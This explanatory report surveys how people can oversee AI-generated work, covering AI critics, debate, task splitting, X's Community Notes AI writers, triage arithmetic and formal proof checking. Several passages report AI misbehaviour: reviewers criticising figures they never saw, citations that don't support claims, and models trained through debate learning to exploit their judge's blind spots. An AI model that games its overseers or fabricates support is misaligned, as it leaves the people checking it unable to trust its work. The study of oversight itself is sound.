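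The American Library Association opposes unpaid review work and accepts lack of staff as a reason to refuse an AI tool. It doesn't set a maximum workload, so a library could adopt its wording and still give one person too much to check. Full Fact, Faktograf and dpa name the people who must review AI output, but their published policies don't limit how much one person reviews. At Faktograf, an editor acts as a second reviewer, which helps only if the editor checks the sources again instead of trusting the first reviewer's approval.

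NewsGuard's line-by-line rule makes a superficial review harder to excuse because it specifies what the native speaker has to do. The tool's design can help too. CNTI (2025) found that the most promising transcription and translation workflows make human review easy. If clicking on a sentence in a transcript plays the matching audio, an editor can check a quotation in seconds instead of searching through an hour of recording.

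Even a careful editor can't detect some errors by reviewing articles one at a time. James Fletcher of the BBC gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which would show up across 10,000 articles but not in one. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* reports that newsroom policies are poorly equipped to deal with subtle bias in tools from outside companies. To find such bias, an organisation has to assign someone to compare many outputs, in addition to the editors who approve each article.

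## What these methods suggest for human oversight of AI

A newsroom whose editors can't keep up with checking AI-assisted work can publish less of it, but it loses more by holding back as AI systems do more of everyone's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how companies can add AI labour by buying computing power, while checking depends on people, whose numbers and skills grow slowly. In the paper's model, the share of AI work that people can verify eventually falls to zero.

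*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that any meaningful check means inspecting at least some fraction of the output, so ten times as much output takes ten times as much checking. Trusting the systems more only partly solves this problem. People can safely inspect a smaller fraction of a reliable system's work, but they first have to check a lot of that work to learn how reliable the system is.

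Some output is also too hard for the person in charge to judge. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify, because a checker must reconstruct the reasoning before deciding whether it is sound. Research on scalable oversight covers both problems. Much of it is about training, where a model learns what to do from the overseer's verdicts, but the same methods could help someone decide whether to accept a finished report.

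### AI-written critiques

One proposal is to have a second AI system list the faults in the first one's work. A person then checks the list instead of searching the whole text, which saves a lot of time if the list is good.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they all caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information from a paper.

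Litvak did not count false alarms. A system that produces 500 criticisms of each paper might find nearly every error and still be useless to a person with one free afternoon, and pooling several systems gives that person more to read. Some criticisms have no basis. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, models that had received only the text of the papers made confident, specific criticisms of the figures.

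In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critique helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was right. With three of five pairs of models, the judge did clearly better than when it heard only from the solver, mainly because it approved fewer wrong solutions. With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

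The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested its criticisms instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and all their judges were AI models. But a similar condition probably applies to people, since an editor who accepts every criticism from an AI reviewer is just trusting the reviewer instead of the system it reviewed.

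### Debate between models

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so a judge who could not find a flaw alone would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single AI adviser that may be arguing for the wrong answer.

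For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. It did not really change among people who questioned a single adviser, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

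These results are encouraging but modest. A person guessing between two answers would score 50 percent on average. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Each group also appears to have had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

AI judges gained less from debate. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that may also be due to chance. This should worry companies that hope to replace human judges with cheaper models.

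An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found that people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The benefit was larger for people who already accepted the scientific consensus than for those who did not, although the second group had more need of correction.

### Breaking a task into parts

Someone who can't judge a long report may still be able to judge its parts. An overseer could split the question "Is this AI system safe to release?" into questions about each experiment, then ask whether the experiment measured the right thing and whether the reported figures match the data. Fact-checkers do much the same when they divide a speech into claims.

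*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) supports splitting the task into parts, but points out that some parts will still require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting the task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

People can also make mistakes when they combine the answers. Suppose four studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If they all rely on the same test and fail whenever it fails, the chance is 1 in 10.

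*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes planning how to verify work when dividing it up, for example by using automatic tests for code and outside auditors for other work. There is little experimental evidence on how well people oversee AI this way, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes tests of scalable oversight in general as limited. Dividing up the checking does expose some hidden errors. By comparing reports with their sources one statement at a time, *Cited but Not Verified* found many statements whose links worked but whose sources didn't support them.

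### Community Notes and AI Note Writers

On X, volunteers already oversee AI-written text on a large scale. Users propose short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. A note appears under the post only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, programs called AI Note Writers have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests giving the raters AI help too, such as a program that points out fabricated evidence, and calls this a form of scalable oversight.

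In two studies of Community Notes on X, AI-written notes got better ratings than human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage almost vanished on posts about AI-generated content. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0 percent of AI notes earned a "helpful" verdict between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. Both studies measured what raters thought of the notes, which can be neutral and well sourced but still wrong.

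Combining human and AI effort does not always improve the result. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), notes that AI drafted and then revised with people's suggestions were less helpful than notes written by people alone or AI alone.

X's Community Notes has too few raters. In October 2026, DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman reported in Indicator's newsletter that 88 percent of all notes were still waiting for enough ratings. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but six automated accounts run by X wrote 55 percent of the notes rated helpful in September, according to the same report. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that in Meta's version, notes on Instagram covered only 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

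The 29 fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed saw Community Notes as an addition to their work. One called it "a good idea that has been badly implemented". They thought it could cover more claims than professionals have time for. But they also thought notes often appeared too late, especially on divisive subjects, because raters who disagree take time to reach consensus. They expected AI to speed up note-writing but worried it would fabricate sources and misread local politics.

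From these interviews, Bozkurt and colleagues developed a model with three stages:

1. In triage, users flag posts, and AI classifies them and decides who should review each one.
2. In the community stage, volunteers write quick notes with AI's help. This suits simple claims, such as an old photograph presented as new.
3. In the expert stage, professional fact-checkers use AI tools to investigate claims that are complex or could do serious harm. Volunteers can also pass difficult claims up to them.

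Nobody has tested this proposed model, which depends heavily on the AI classification in the first stage. If the software mistakes a dangerous medical rumour for a simple claim, experts will see it only if a volunteer notices and passes it on. The interviewees may also have a financial interest in the model, since it gives professional fact-checkers a permanent role and Bozkurt and colleagues want platforms to help pay for it. The interviews were only in English, which may have kept some organisations from taking part.

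### Routing by stakes

Five habits of librarians, fact-checkers and investigators could serve as rules for overseeing AI. The most familiar is to focus checking where a mistake would do the most harm. For example, an overseer could have a pharmacist check every drug dose an AI gives and let film summaries through unchecked.

X's own AI writer shows that software can usefully sort posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it handled a feed of 682,889 posts in June 2026. A sorting model passed on only 17.1 percent of them, but these included about three-quarters of the posts in the feed that had a helpful human-written note. However, the model selects posts likely to earn such a note, and notes on posts that few people have seen rarely get enough ratings. It could therefore skip a harmful rumour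 in a small community.

The number of errors that checkers catch depends heavily on how claims are sorted for checking, as an invented example shows. Suppose an organisation receives 200 AI outputs a day, each containing ten claims, and 3 percent of those 2,000 claims are wrong, which makes 60 errors. Checking a claim takes six minutes, so 40 staff hours cover 400 claims, or a fifth of the total. Checkers spot 80 percent of the errors in the claims they check.

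| How staff choose the 400 claims | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors missed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor triage (10 percent of the errors) | 6 | about 5 | about 55 |
| At random (20 percent) | 12 | about 10 | about 50 |
| Good triage (60 percent) | 36 | about 29 | about 31 |
| Perfect triage (all the errors) | 60 | 48 | 12 |

Good triage triples the number of errors caught without extra staff, but triage can easily do worse than choosing claims at random. If the software picks out claims with numbers, for example, while most errors are in statements about causes, staff will spend their time confirming correct figures.

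The organisation wouldn't notice this from the errors it catches, because it doesn't know how many there are in total. It could find out by using four of the 40 hours to check randomly chosen claims that triage would have skipped. Over 20 working days, staff would check 800 of these and find about 10 errors if triage was good, or about 22 if it was poor. With good triage, the test would mean catching two or three fewer errors a day, which seems acceptable.

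Errors also differ in importance. A high-stakes claim can be almost certainly right, so an organisation that chooses what to check only by stakes may catch fewer errors than in the table but prevent more harm. It needs to decide whether it wants to catch more errors or prevent more harm. If the number of outputs doubles while the staff stays the same, random checking still catches about ten errors a day, but there are now 120 to find.

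The 80 percent detection rate combines two kinds of failure, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats separately: the rate at which a check passes a false claim, and the rate at which a person carries out the check incorrectly. A librarian who searches only for titles will miss a real title with invented authors, however carefully they search, so they need a better procedure. Misreading a year at the end of a long shift is an error in carrying out the check, and the librarian needs a break.

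### Checking the source before the content

Fact-checkers find out who runs an unfamiliar website before they read its articles. Overseers of AI can similarly check what material a system worked from before they read its output. If an AI agent was supposed to summarise 50 reports and the software's log shows that it opened 12, the overseer can reject the summary without reading it. Even an overseer who knew nothing about the subject could use this check to catch the AI reviews that criticised figures the models had never received.

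X applies a simple version of this rule. Before an AI writer can publish notes for rating, at least 95 percent of its 50 latest notes must have working links. Miller and colleagues explain that X's own AI writer also compares screenshots of a post with screenshots of the pages its note cites. To write that a picture is old, it must cite a page that shows the same picture.

DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that many websites block or hinder bots. An automated check may therefore fail to open a genuine page that a person could read.

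Looking things up can also leave people more confident in a wrong answer. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4, told them that the model was right most but not all of the time, and let them research the answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. As the title suggests, this may be because people look for evidence that agrees with what they have just read. In another study by the same team, people who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, though not overall. An overseer might therefore search for evidence against a claim before searching for evidence that supports it.

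### A traceable source for each claim

If a claim comes with a link to the exact passage that supports it, the checker only has to compare the two. In the example of the 40 staff hours, suppose this cut each check from six minutes to three. Staff could then check 800 claims a day and would catch about 19 errors instead of 10, even if they chose the claims at random.

*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents. It shows the reasons for each AI verdict alongside excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clause, so that a reviewer can check the verdict without repeating the whole evaluation.

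A checker who lacks the source can judge only how a text reads. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference in which a second model screened AI-written reviews of papers and people inspected every review it flagged. Because the second model did not receive the papers, it could detect a vague or rude review but could not tell whether a plausible criticism was true.

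Requiring AI to link each claim to a source works only if someone opens the links, since models often cite real sources that don't support the claim. Checking links also won't reveal omissions. A summary of a drug trial could link every sentence to the right page and still leave out patient deaths. To catch that, a checker has to read the trial report first and decide what the summary should contain, much as a cataloguer might choose subject headings before looking at the AI's suggestions.

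Some claims have no single source. "The evidence suggests that this policy works" may rest on 30 studies and a judgement about which of them are good. Links to all 30 help, but a reader still has to judge how the writer weighed them.

### An independent checker

A second opinion is most useful when the person giving it hasn't seen the first. DOCUEVAL therefore requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influences which issues human reviewers notice. Five reviewers who all read the same critique first therefore provide much less independent scrutiny than five who evaluate the work on their own first.

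The experiments by Carro and colleagues also support having judges decide separately. After a debate, people were most accurate, at 65.3 percent, when the researchers combined their individual verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, minority judges were instead more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8 percent) than a correct one (11.1 percent).

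For checking an AI model's answers, a model from a different family may be more useful than a stronger one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from another family detected errors on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge as well as a much stronger model did. A stronger checker helped on a set of trivia questions, however, and models from different companies can still share errors.

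Having two people check each claim independently also takes twice the staff time. If each spots 80 percent of errors, together they spot 96 percent. But the 40 staff hours then cover only 200 claims, which contain six errors if chosen at random, and the pair would catch nearly all six. If they checked different claims instead, they would cover 400 and catch about ten errors. Double checking makes sense for the drug doses, where one missed error could kill someone, but probably not for the rest.

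### Records of failed searches and corrections

A librarian who notes where they searched for a missing article saves the next librarian from repeating the search. Staff can also use records to calculate error rates, and other people can use them if they are public. R Street could compare AI and human note writers because X publishes the notes and ratings from Community Notes, including notes that failed.

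X's AI writer uses its past failures to screen new drafts. Before it submits a note, a model compares the draft with 100 recent notes that raters found helpful and 100 that they rejected or that the program deleted because of poor ratings. The model blocks drafts that repeat an identifiable mistake. The idea is sensible, but Miller and colleagues evaluated the writer as a whole and did not report how much this step contributes.

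Records can mislead. Someone copying the entry "not found in two catalogues" can turn it into "does not exist". A log of corrections contains only the errors that reviewers noticed, so a system will look most accurate where checking is weakest. If developers train the system on that log, it may learn to avoid complaints instead of errors. X trains one of its note-writing models on what people previously found helpful, so the training would reward a confident falsehood that appealed to both left and right.

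### Work that has no outside record

All five rules come from people who compare claims with something outside the text, such as a catalogue, a court record or a satellite image. There may be nothing comparable for a new mathematical proof. A librarian can confirm that the theorems it cites exist, but someone still has to work through the argument to find out whether each step follows from the one before. Long programs are similarly hard to check, because a program that works on 1,000 test inputs can still fail on the next one.

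Computer-checked proofs avoid much of this difficulty. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how unreliable the author was or how long the proof is. People can apply the same method to software by proving that a program has a certain property for every possible input.

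People still have to check that the formal statement means what they wanted to prove. Suppose an AI system proves that a banking program never loses money in a transfer, but the formal definition of "transfer" leaves out payments between currencies. The proof is correct, but the bank could still lose money on those payments. Reading a one-page statement is much easier than reading a 300-page proof, but it takes someone who knows both the formal language and banking.

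Most of what people ask AI to do has no formal definition of success, and nobody can write one for a fair summary of a war or a wise reform of a school. Research on oversight has a related weakness. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and puzzles because they could check the answers automatically, and they say it is an open question whether their results hold for subjects where answers can't be checked that way.

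Librarians can also keep using the same catalogue search to catch invented journal articles, because the chatbot was not trained in response to their checks. Overseers of AI may lose this advantage, since a model trained to win a particular judge's approval can learn that judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training models through debate improved their accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the weaker model that judged them. If a checking method becomes part of training, its past error rate may be a poor guide to the errors it misses now.
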